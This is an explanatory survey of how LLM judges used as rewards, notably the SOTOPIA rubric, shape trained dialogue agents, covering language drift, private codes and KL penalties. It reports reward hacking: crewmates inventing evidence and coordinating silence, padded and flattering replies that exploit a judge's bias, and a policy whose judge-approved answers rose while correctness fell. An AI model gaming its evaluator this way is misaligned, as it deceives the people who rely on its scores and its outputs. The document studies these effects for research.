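# How language-model judges change the way trained dialogue agents talk

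## How does a language model come to score conversations between agents?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word should come next. A language-model agent is such a model taking part in a conversation, often playing a character with a private goal, such as selling a car for at least $3,400 or getting a friend to share a blanket. Its partner is usually a language model as well. To train these agents to negotiate, persuade and cooperate, researchers need a score for how well each conversation went. That score usually comes from another language model, the judge, which reads the transcript and fills in a score sheet.

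Much of this research uses the same scoring criteria, which come from SOTOPIA, a simulated social environment. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *SOTOPIA* (2023), mainly to test how models handle social situations.

### One episode from start to finish

SOTOPIA contains 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with an occupation, a personality, a way of making decisions and a secret. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, drafted most of this material, and the researchers corrected it by hand. For each episode, the program picks a scenario, casts two characters and gives each a goal that the other cannot see. Their relationship determines what else they know about each other. Friends see each other's full profile except the secret, while strangers see none of it.

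In the conference version of the paper, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two friends, Mia and William, who are camping in the wilderness on a suddenly cold night. They have one blanket, and William's goal is to keep it for himself while Mia's is to make him share it. Mia asks for the blanket, and William answers that he is cold too and needs it more. She suggests sharing it to keep them both warm, but he says he is not comfortable being that close to her. Mia gives in and says she will put on more clothes. In her last move, she puts them on and moves away from William, a physical action that SOTOPIA also represents as text. The episode could have run longer, since the limit is 20 turns unless someone leaves first.

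The judge must now write out its reasoning and then give a whole-number score for each character on each of seven dimensions. It concludes that Mia did not achieve her goal and that the friendship seems worse for the attempt. On the scales below, that means a low score for goal completion and a relationship score below zero.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character reached its private goal |
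| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour is natural and fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the tie between the two, or the character's reputation, got better or worse |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character let slip something it wanted to hide |
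| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke a norm or a law |

The last two scales have a maximum of zero because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and lawfulness as a baseline. Studies often report the plain average of all seven scales, which can be at most about 5.7.

To score believability, the judge has to consider whether the character repeats the other's words for no reason and whether it is "being overly polite considering the context". The judge can therefore mark down empty courtesy, but only in one of the rubric's seven dimensions.

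### Why use a judge at all

A maths answer can be checked against an answer key, and code can be checked with tests. Social tasks mostly lack such checks, as Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sotopia-RL*, because a misleading claim can win a negotiation, and a remark that does nothing for the goal can build the rapport that later makes agreement possible.

People can rate such conversations, but slowly. Zhou and colleagues paid crowd workers $12.40 an hour and used two raters per episode, each of whom needed 10 to 15 minutes. Only 43 of 235 workers passed the qualification task. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on about 3,200 SOTOPIA conversations. At the crowd workers' pace, with two raters per conversation, rating them would have taken about 1,070 to 1,600 hours of work. The raters would also have had to be available throughout training,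 because the agent produces the conversations as it trains. A judge model can rate a conversation in seconds. In *SOTOPIA-S4*, a toolkit for running such simulations, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) describe automatic evaluation as a quick tool for a preliminary look and do not claim that it is better than human evaluation.

Whether a conversation has an answer key depends partly on the situation chosen. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 everyday coordination problems whose outcome a program can check, such as two neighbours splitting a $240 bill for a fence when each has a private limit. After talking, both agents separately record what they agreed, and the program tests whether the records match and respect both limits. The benchmark also relies on a judge to decide whether the conversation supports the recorded plan, so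 it is not purely a program's check. Of the conversations that a judge had rated 8 or higher for goal completion, 36% failed the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 9.61 for goal completion and passed 52% of the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.54 and passed 82.5% of the time. Still, it is hard to see what a program would check when the goal is to be forgiven after a quarrel, and SOTOPIA has many goals like that.

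### How well GPT-4 matched human raters

Before relying on GPT-4 as a judge, Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings on about two hundred episodes. The human raters had the same instructions and did not know whether a model or a person had played a given character. The researchers measured agreement with Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

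For characters that models played, GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 on goal completion, 0.62 on financial benefit and 0.56 on relationship. The correlation was weaker on believability (0.45), knowledge and social rules (0.33 each) and secrets (0.22). For characters that people played, it was 0.78 on goal completion but fell to 0.27 on believability and 0.34 on financial benefit. The human raters agreed only moderately among themselves, so correlations near 1 shouldn't be expected. GPT-4 was most trustworthy on goal completion, which is partly why later researchers chose that dimension as their main training signal.

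A judge's scores can correlate with human scores and still be higher overall, as GPT-4's tended to be. When GPT-4 disagreed with the average human, it more often scored higher, most clearly on secrets and social rules. The judge–human gap is the difference between the judge's score and the human score for the same conversations. It was present from the start and varied with the agent and the task. The averages in the SOTOPIA paper allow only a rough estimate of the gap, because the two sets do not cover exactly the same episodes. For Llama-2, GPT-4 gave a mean believability of 8.10 where people gave 4.28, and a mean goal completion of 5.38 where people gave 4.27. For characters that GPT-4 itself played, mean goal completion was 7.62 from the judge and 7.30 from people. On a small set of hard tasks with human partners, the judge scored lower than people did, at 4.85 against 5.25.

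All these figures come from agents that Zhou and colleagues had only prompted, meaning they gave a ready-made model a scenario and a character and let it talk. Nobody had trained these agents on the judge's scores, so we would need a new measurement to know whether the correlation of 0.71 also holds for agents trained that way.

The prompted agents already talked differently from people before any training on a judge's scores. On the hard tasks, human players averaged 16.8 words a turn and GPT-4 averaged 45.5. GPT-4 also often rephrased what the other speaker had just said before answering. Showing that a judge made trained agents wordy therefore requires comparing them with the same model before that training.

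### From a score to training

As a next step, Zhou and colleagues suggested using the automatic scores as rewards, the numbers that training tries to increase. Training changes the agent's policy, its current rule for choosing its next utterance. The policy gives a probability to every possible utterance, given the conversation so far and the agent's private goal. A judge's score is a reward only if training uses it. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026), for example, the model DeepSeek-v4-pro grades finished dialogues on the SOTOPIA rubric, but training never uses those grades.

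The simplest way to train a model on scores is to collect many conversations, keep those with high scores and have the model imitate them. Wang, Yu and colleagues did this in *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), using GPT-4's ratings of goal completion. Another way is to use preference pairs, each made up of two versions of the same stretch of dialogue, with the better one marked as preferred. Training then makes the preferred version more likely relative to the other. SDPO, a method by Kong and colleagues, does this with segments of a conversation.

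Reinforcement learning does away with the fixed pile of examples. The current policy holds a conversation, the judge scores it, and the algorithm makes the agent's utterances more likely if the score beat expectations and less likely if it fell short. The amount by which the score beat or missed expectations is the advantage, A. Two algorithms dominate, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As Jiang and colleagues set out, both maximise the average of this quantity over the words the agent produced:

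min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here r is the probability of a word under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and ε is a small number. Clipping removes any gain from moving r far above 1 for a good word or far below 1 for a bad one, which keeps each policy update small.

PPO and GRPO differ in how they estimate the expected reward. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict it, while GRPO runs several attempts from the same starting point and compares each with the rest. Suppose four attempts score 5, 6, 6 and 9. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, and every word in the fourth attempt gets the same +1.67. Adding two points to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, so a judge that overrates every conversation by the same amount does no harm here. The policy is steered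 by the differences in score between conversations. The simplest version of the method uses the goal completion score itself as the reward, and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) includes it as a baseline.

Many small updates can still add up to a large change in the policy. Many training set-ups therefore add a KL penalty (named after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure), which lowers the reward when the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. For each word the policy produces, the researcher divides its current probability by its probability under the starting model and takes the natural logarithm. A word that has gone from 0.1 to 0.4 contributes about 1.39. The researcher then multiplies the average of these values by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the reward.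 A heavier weight keeps the agent closer to its old way of talking but also limits how much it can learn from the reward.

The agent can practise with a frozen partner, meaning one that training does not update, as in Kang and colleagues' work, or with copies of itself, which is called self-play. Jiang and colleagues let one model play every role, had GPT-5 rate each participant on all seven SOTOPIA dimensions at the end, and used the combined score as that participant's reward. GPT-5-Chat, a close relative of the training judge, then did the evaluation, so the reported gains are not fully independent of that judge. In self-play, two copies that adjust to each other can also settle into private codes.

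A single score at the end also leaves it unclear which utterance earned it. If William gets a 9 for keeping the blanket, the credit could belong to his claim to be colder or to his remark about sitting too close. Rewarding the whole conversation rewards even the pointless utterances, while rewarding each utterance separately requires dividing up the credit. Yu and colleagues have GPT-4o read the finished conversation and give each utterance a share between 0 and 1, which they multiply by the final score, so a share of one third in a 9-point conversation is worth 3. They then train a smaller model to predict these values from the conversation up to that point, and use its predictions as rewards during training. This makes the credit more specific, but it relies on a second judgement by a language model. Kang and colleagues avoid that second judgement in their checkable tasks by asking the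 agent after every turn what plan it would record if the conversation stopped there. The turns after which the plan becomes right receive part of the final reward in advance, and the total stays the same.

The dimensions included in the reward also vary. Wang and colleagues selected on goal completion alone, while Yu and colleagues combined goal completion, relationship and knowledge. Neither reward included believability, the dimension that contains the check for excess politeness.

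Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Jiang and colleagues encountered it in their own training. Yu and colleagues give a testable definition, under which an improvement counts as reward hacking if it appears only with one particular partner or judge, or if it fails to carry over to people. I think the test with people is the most demanding, because a phrase that every judge model overrates would still score too high after any change of partner or judge.

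When an agent is trained with a judge's scores as its reward, does its language shift toward what the judge overrates, such as length, stock politeness and easy promises, without the conversation improving? How does this differ from the older problem of agents developing a private code as they adapt to each other?

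## What is language drift when agents are rewarded for understanding each other?

Before language models could judge a conversation, researchers usually rewarded agents for completing a task together. A speaker sent a message, a listener acted on it, and both earned a reward if the action was right. The reward did not depend on whether a person could have understood the message. Agents that learned from scratch developed codes with little resemblance to human language, so researchers tried starting with agents that could already use some English, but their English deteriorated during training.

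Language drift happens when an agent's language moves away from ordinary human usage as it trains for reward. The drift is co-adaptive when it comes from speaker and listener adjusting to each other, and it can end in a code that only the two of them can use.

### A translation game with English in the middle

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game that let them measure the drift directly. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second agent, which sees only the English, translates it into German. Each agent had first learned its own language pair from TED talks, so the messages between them began as real, if clumsy, English. Lee and colleagues then trained the pair together on photo captions that exist in all three languages.

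The first agent's reward was

R = log p(correct German sentence | English message)

where p is the probability that the second agent gives to the correct German after reading the message. The second agent trained to raise the same probability. The speaker was therefore learning to write whatever the listener could use, while the listener was learning to read whatever the speaker wrote. The English captions played no part in this training. Lee and colleagues kept them for evaluation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

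Joint training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and cut the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. The message contained no word for "man", but the listener produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. One speaker wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions where a person had written "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the agents must have settled on that meaning between themselves.

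The messages also became far too long. The speaker had no incentive to end a sentence and kept repeating itself, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French original. Training can evidently produce long, repetitive text even without a judge that overrates length.

The researchers added two terms to the speaker's reward to repair its English. The fluency term was the log probability of the message under a language model trained on ordinary English text. The visual grounding term came from a model that matches captions to photographs, and it was higher when the message fitted the photograph that the French caption described.

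| What the agents trained on | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German reward, with the speaker frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| German reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German reward and fluency | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| German reward, fluency and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The fluency term restored most of the grammar but could leave out content. With it, the message about the old man became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks and missing the jacket's colour. When grounding was added, the speaker wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". Lee and colleagues found no swaps like "punk" for "child" in the model that had both terms. The fluency model in these examples was trained on Wikipedia. Combining grounding with a fluency model trained on image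 captions brought the English score to 26.24, close to its starting value.

The agents could work well together without a private code. When the speaker was frozen, training only the listener still produced about three quarters of the gain in German. The pairs whose English stayed closest to normal produced better German than the pair that drifted freely.

### Bad grammar, wrong meanings and private readings

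A message can drift in ways that a fluency score would miss. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguished three kinds of drift using a picture game. The speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and the listener has to pick the scene described. Both receive +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Most of the speakers started from a model trained to write captions. Lazaridou and colleagues tested the speakers both with the listener from training and with human listeners.

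Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. A speaker trained on the reward without a KL penalty described a camping scene as "it is camping" and then kept repeating the last word. The measure is the log probability of the message under an ordinary language model, where values closer to zero mean more ordinary English. The original captioning model averaged −8.63, the speaker trained without the penalty −442, and the same kind of speaker trained with it −11.75.

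In semantic drift, the sentence may be grammatical, but its words no longer fit the picture. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" to mean the ground. The measure of semantic drift is the sentence's log probability under a model that also sees the target picture. That speaker averaged −8.79, compared with −7.72 for the captioning model. The difference is small, so an occasional swapped word may barely change the average.

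Pragmatic drift can occur even when a sentence is fluent and true, if the speaker and listener share a reading of it that people do not. To isolate this, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. In one round it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both the target and the other picture. A person could only guess, yet the trained listener picked correctly. Perhaps the phrase had come to mean to the two agents that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the target picture was darker.

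Pragmatic drift is measured here as the trained listener's success rate minus the human success rate. When the image-processing networks were frozen, the trained listener chose correctly 88% of the time and people 92%. When training also updated those networks in both agents, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and the human rate fell to 88%. Every message was still a correct caption written by a person, so checks on grammar and accuracy would have missed the drift.

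The KL penalty improved the speaker's grammar much more than its communication with people. Human listeners picked the right picture 62% of the time with the speaker trained without the penalty and 69% with the one trained with it. They picked correctly 78% of the time with the captioning model, which had never trained on the game. Lazaridou and colleagues got better results by leaving the captioning model unchanged and training a separate component to choose among 20 of its sentences. With the best speaker of this type, people picked the right picture 86% of the time.

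They also tried a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. With a frozen listener, the two can't adapt to each other, but the speaker can still learn the listener's peculiarities. One speaker from the earlier experiments had scored 81% with both this listener and people. When they trained that type of speaker with the frozen listener, it scored 93% with the listener and 86% with people. A second type went from 71% with both to 80% with the listener and 68% with people. A third scored 88% with the listener and 87% with people. So even when the listener was frozen, higher scores with it didn't guarantee equally better communication with people. A speaker trained with a frozen judge is in a similar position.

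### Relearning the language in short lessons

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, went back to the translation game with a remedy that needs neither photographs nor a fluency model. They took the idea from research on how human languages keep their structure when each generation learns from the one before. Training starts with the two pretrained translators, called students, and repeats this cycle:

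1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the French-to-German task for 4,000 updates, during which their English may start to drift.
3. Let the French-to-English teacher translate the training sentences, taking its most probable next word each time.
4. Train the French-to-English student to imitate those translations, for only 200 updates.
5. Freeze that student and give the English-to-German student 300 updates to get used to its messages.
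6. Copy the updated students and begin again.

The short imitation phase does the most to limit drift. It gives the student time to learn the regular patterns in the teacher's English but not to memorise all its oddities. After most of these phases, a separate language model gave the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising.

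The translators started with BLEU scores of 29.39 for English and 15.68 for German. Ordinary joint training raised German to 27.11 but lowered English to 14.5. Seeded iterated learning raised German to 28.29 and kept English at 29.4. Capping message length alone would have left English at 23.41, so much of the drop in the ordinary run came with overlong messages, which BLEU penalises heavily. In a small comparison, 22 people preferred the English from seeded iterated learning to that from ordinary joint training in 86% to 88% of pairs.

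The new method kept a stable score but still produced some bad English. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, it produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". Its students also saw no human text after their initial training. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that, as a result, the trained speaker gave real human translations a lower probability than a rival method, supervised self-play, did. Supervised self-play mixes human text into every update, but its English score collapsed after about 150,000 steps, around the time the updates for the task and those for the human text began to pull in opposite directions. The researchers then combined the methods by training the teachers on both the task and human text, while the students only imitated the teachers. This avoided the collapse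 and gave the highest English score, though supervised self-play still modelled human translations better.

### The silent crewmates

The speakers in these games were small networks that sent one message at a time. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a pretrained language model of 1.5 billion parameters and studied group discussions in a text version of the video game *Among Us*. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter, whose identity they don't know, tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice in free-form English, and then everyone votes on whom to eject.

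The crewmates earned rewards for completing tasks and for winning. In the full method, a crewmate also earned a reward for each message that made the living crewmates more confident about the true imposter. No judge scored the style of the discussion. A KL penalty was supposed to keep the discussion in English, and its weight needed careful tuning. When Sarkar and colleagues set the weight too low, all the models trained by reinforcement learning began producing random tokens within a few rounds of self-play and stopped getting better at the game. The French and German translators gained something from their strange English, but here the language seems simply to have broken down.

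When all the crewmates trained at once, they sometimes learned to produce blank lines on their turns, so that only the imposter spoke, and then voted out the speaker. In another strategy, they all waited in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or vote out whoever left. These strategies won nearly every game in the first round of self-play. Sarkar and colleagues describe them as problems they met during development and do not count how often they occurred.

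Silence identified a crewmate only because every crewmate kept silent and the imposter did not know the rule. An imposter who learns the rule can keep quiet too, and a newcomer who honestly reports seeing the murder breaks it and gets ejected. The extra meaning of "punk" and of Mike's hat likewise exists only in what the partners have learned together, so knowing English isn't enough for an outsider to understand it. The agents have no reason to avoid such conventions during training, since their reward depends on the partners they have and isn't reduced when strangers can't read their code.

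The remedy was to include one crewmate that had learned to identify imposters from observations and messages but was no longer being trained. It did not learn the team's new habits, so the others could no longer rely on a rule that everyone shared. With this crewmate and the rewards for useful messages, the team won about twice as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning. It still won 51% to 56% of games after several rounds against imposters trained to beat it.

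The crewmates' messages were now readable but not always true. Crewmates often invented evidence and told the others whatever was most convincing. The reward for a message depended on whether it moved the others' suspicion towards the real imposter, and a made-up sighting could do that as well as a real one.

### Drift without a partner or a style judge

A model's language can also drift when it works alone. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a preprint from October, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study models that write out their reasoning and then give an answer. In their version of reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. No partner adapts to the reasoning, and no judge scores its style.

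They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over problems x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here P(· | x) is the probability that a person would write each combination of reasoning and answer for problem x. As in the KL penalty, KL is an average log ratio, but here it compares P with π and averages over what people would write, so it is large when the model gives human-like text very little probability. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only require that it exists.

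The first theorem is that rewarding only the answer puts no finite limit on drift. A model could shift nearly all its probability to a bizarre chain of reasoning without losing reward, as long as it answered correctly at least as often. The second theorem is that drift does have a finite limit when a model learns by imitating a fixed set of worked solutions, because each step must keep the model at least as close to those solutions as it was before. That limit may still be high. Sullivan and Koller point out that a particular imitation run could drift further than a particular reward run.

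Their third theorem is more contentious. It states that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward. They conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without giving up performance. But their measure of drift counts answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a yes-or-no problem wrong 20% of the time. A model that errs once in 100 attempts has a drift of about 0.43 on the answer alone, and one that errs once in 10,000 has about 1.34, even if both write flawless English. Drift goes to infinity as the model's error rate approaches zero.

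Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that copied their reasoning and still answered correctly would have to be using the words in a new sense. This is a fair point about copied mistakes, but a model could also write, in plain English, correct reasoning that people rarely think of. The theorem does not rule this out, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it experimentally.

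Sullivan and Koller compared training by reward with training by imitation. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. They trained each model five times with each method, using a different random seed each time. To test legibility, they cut the trained models' reasoning off at ten points and asked three other language models to guess the final answer without seeing the problem. A guess counted if it matched the answer the trained model went on to give, even if that answer was wrong.

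Over the ten cut-offs, the reward-trained models were harder to follow than the imitation-trained ones for Llama (a difference of −0.24) and Gemma (−0.17), but not for Qwen (+0.02). Matching the two methods on accuracy barely changed this. Sullivan and Koller then had models from the other four seeds guess instead. Reward-trained models followed one another's reasoning less well than imitation-trained ones did for Llama (−0.17) and Gemma (−0.09), but much better for Qwen (+0.56). Sullivan and Koller infer that each Llama and Gemma run had drifted in its own direction.

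Part of that difference may come from the comparison group. The imitation-trained models had all copied the same worked solutions, so they could be expected to follow each other. For Qwen, about two thirds of the gain in accuracy came from learning to stop after the first answer, and Sullivan and Koller argue that drift appears mainly when a model has to discover a new way of solving a task. This is still a hypothesis, because it rests on one exception among three models and a single dataset.

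The drifted reasoning was mostly readable. For a problem about buying shoes, a Llama model trained by imitation wrote "He bought 2 * 3 = 6 pairs". One trained with rewards began "The shoes for John's 3 children are 2 pairs of shoes" and took three long sentences to reach the same answer, $360. Sullivan and Koller offer such examples as anecdotes, but the examples show wordy, formulaic language after training in which no judge scored the wording. They deliberately leave out cases that look like reward hacking, such as models that learned to repeat a single token because a sentiment classifier supplied the reward.

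## Why does a judge's score pull language in a different direction?

Agents trained only to understand each other have no reason to prefer English to a code they both know. A small game shows why, and what changes when a judge gives the score.

### Swapping "red" and "blue"

A speaker sees a red or a blue ball and sends one word. The listener sees only the word and picks a ball, and both earn 1 point if it is the color the speaker saw. With ordinary English they earn the point every time. If both agents swap the words, so that the speaker sends "blue" for the red ball and the listener picks the red ball on hearing "blue", they still earn the point every time.

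The same holds for any number of messages. The expected reward is

average over objects o of Σ S(m | o) × L(o | m)

where the sum runs over the possible messages m. S(m | o) is the probability that the speaker sends m for object o, and L(o | m) is the probability that the listener picks o after reading m. A one-to-one relabelling replaces each message with another and never gives two messages the same replacement. If both agents adopt it, the sum has the same terms in a different order, so the reward stays the same. With ten objects and ten words there are 3,628,800 perfect codes, and English is only one of them.

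Agents may not move from English to the swapped code even though both earn the same reward. If only the speaker swaps the words, the pair scores zero. Suppose each agent independently uses the swapped code in a share s of the rounds. They succeed when their codes match, which happens with probability s² + (1 − s)². This probability is 0.82 when s is 10% and 0.5 when s is 50%, so a pair that consistently uses English would lose reward as it began to swap words, and training would push it back. A listener has no settled interpretation of a word it rarely encounters, which may be how "punk" could come to mean "child" in the translation game of Lee and colleagues.

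The argument also depends on all messages taking the same effort to send. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) studies signals that have no prior meaning but take different amounts of effort, in a setting where some intentions are more common than others. Two strangers can then each work out that the signal requiring the least effort should go with the most common intention. They have no such clue in the game with the balls.

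Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, meaning cooperation with a partner the agent has never trained with. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, attribute some failures to agents having no good way to break such symmetries. Conventions from self-play can therefore fail with new partners, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out. An English-speaking pair and a swapped pair both play the ball game perfectly, but a speaker from one and a listener from the other score zero. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), a study of agents that communicate by sketching, similarly describes language drift as co-adaptation away from meanings that outsiders can interpret. In that study, larger populations of agents developed signals that other groups understood better.

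A reward for fluent English narrows the set of codes agents can use, but doesn't determine which of the remaining codes they use. Lee and colleagues give the example of agents communicating "2 elephants and 1 lion". Without constraints, the agents might send "floopy globber". With a fluency reward, they might send "democracy is a political system", which is good English and works just as well if the listener has learned what it stands for.

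### What a frozen judge changes

Adding a frozen judge breaks the tie between the two codes. The judge is given the ball and the word, and gives 1 point if the word describes the ball in ordinary English. The English-speaking pair still scores 1, but the swapped pair scores 0, even though its listener picks the right ball every time. Both agents in the swapped pair changed how they use the words, while the judge still scores the words by their ordinary meanings.

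This works only if the judge reads the messages. A judge that sees only which ball the listener picked would give both codes full marks. The judge also has to stay frozen. If researchers kept retraining it on the agents' successful games, it could learn the swapped code along with them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes such co-adaptation from adaptation to a fixed evaluator.

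Even a frozen judge constrains only the differences in language that affect its score. If it gives "that works for me" and "sounds good to me" the same score, two agents that train together could use the choice between these phrases to signal how far each is willing to go on price. This would resemble the caption about Mike's hat, which was true and fluent, but from which the trained listener learned more than a person did.

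The two kinds of drift should also differ across training runs. When many codes earn the same reward, separate runs can end up with different codes. Sullivan and Koller found signs of this in their Llama and Gemma models, although those models were solving maths problems alone. With a shared judge, language should tend to move in the same direction in every run, because the judge overrates the same features each time. This is a prediction from the argument, and it would fail if training exploited a different weakness in the judge each time.

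### Quality plus a bonus

The judge rules out the swapped code, but it may still prefer one ordinary English reply to another for a bad reason. Its score for a reply x can be written as

r(x) = q(x) + b(x)

Here q(x) is the reply's quality, defined as the score careful human raters would give it on the same scale. The bonus b(x) is what the judge adds or subtracts for surface features such as length or polite phrases. Its average over a set of conversations is the judge–human gap. Only differences in the bonus between replies affect training, as with the advantages in GRPO.

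Wahi reports a case from a production system in which wording alone seems to have made explanations much more likely to pass a judge's check. After a revised prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The model was not retrained.

Without a KL penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several texts if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and stress that it would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly. A collapsed agent would give the same reply to the same situation every time. Repetitive language is therefore weak evidence of a faulty judge, because maximising a perfect judge's score can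 produce it too.

With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise

average r(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average is over replies from the trained policy π, and π₀ is the starting model. The number β (beta) is the weight of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues give the policy that maximises this expression:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The new probability of a reply x is π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where π₀(x) is its old probability and r(x) is its score. Z is the sum of π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. A smaller β shifts the probabilities more strongly towards high-scoring replies.

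The result follows from a rearrangement. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective turns it into

β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) prove in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* that this optimum is unique under mild conditions. A real training run only approximates it.

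For two replies of equal quality, q cancels and leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in bonus / β)

### The price of padding and the price of a code

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent can answer plainly or pad its reply with thanks and restatements that don't change the quality. It starts with a 5% chance of padding. The judge scores padded replies 0.5 points higher, and β is 0.1.

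The exponential of 0.5/0.1 is about 148. Padded replies now have a weight of 0.05 × 148 = 7.4, while plain replies keep theirs of 0.95. The new probability of padding is 7.4 / (7.4 + 0.95), or about 89%. The KL divergence is

0.887 × ln(0.887/0.05) + 0.113 × ln(0.113/0.95) ≈ 2.3 nats

KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23 points. The average bonus has risen from 0.025 to 0.443 points, an increase larger than the penalty.

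| Penalty weight β | Chance of padding after training | KL in nats | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 89% | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 3.0 | 0.15 |

A heavy penalty would keep padding rare, but it would hold back real improvement just as much. If the rare replies were 0.5 points better and got no bonus, every number in the table would be the same. The formula contains only the total score r, so the penalty cannot separate quality from bonus.

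By contrast, suppose all replies in a private code have a combined starting probability of 10⁻²⁰. Moving nearly all probability to them would take the model ln(10²⁰), or about 46 nats, from its starting point, for a penalty of 4.6 points. If the judge gave the code the same 0.5-point bonus, the code's probability would rise only to about 10⁻¹⁸. The judge would have to score it 4.6 points above ordinary replies for the two to become equally likely. The same penalty can therefore keep the code extremely rare while allowing a pleasing style to become more common, because the starting model already produces that style fairly often.

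Some codes incur a smaller penalty. If a model already used one word in place of another once in 10,000 times, making that swap permanent would add a penalty of about 9 nats, or 0.9 points. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing an entirely new language than a few odd words.

The KL penalty for padding also depends on what the judge scores. In SOTOPIA the judge usually scores a whole conversation. Suppose the agent speaks ten times and earns the 0.5-point bonus only if it pads all ten replies. A model that pads one reply is likely to pad the next, and if 5% of its conversations are padded throughout before training, the original calculation applies unchanged. If each reply instead had an independent 5% chance of padding, the probability of padding all ten would be about 10⁻¹³. Making such conversations the norm would then add about 30 nats of KL, a penalty of 3 points, which is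 far more than the bonus. These calculations add up the KL over all the words, so a set-up that averages it per word would penalise long replies less.

Wahi gives a general limit on how much a policy can gain from a judge's errors. If those errors span a range of M points, the average overrating can grow by at most M × √(KL/2). Because the growth can never exceed M anyway, the limit adds no information once KL reaches 2 nats. The padding example is already past 2 nats.

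### How far training moves before it fools a judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared a judge's verdicts with actual accuracy on single-turn maths, using policies with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. The judge was frozen and decided whether each solution looked correct without seeing the right answer. Over 150 training steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

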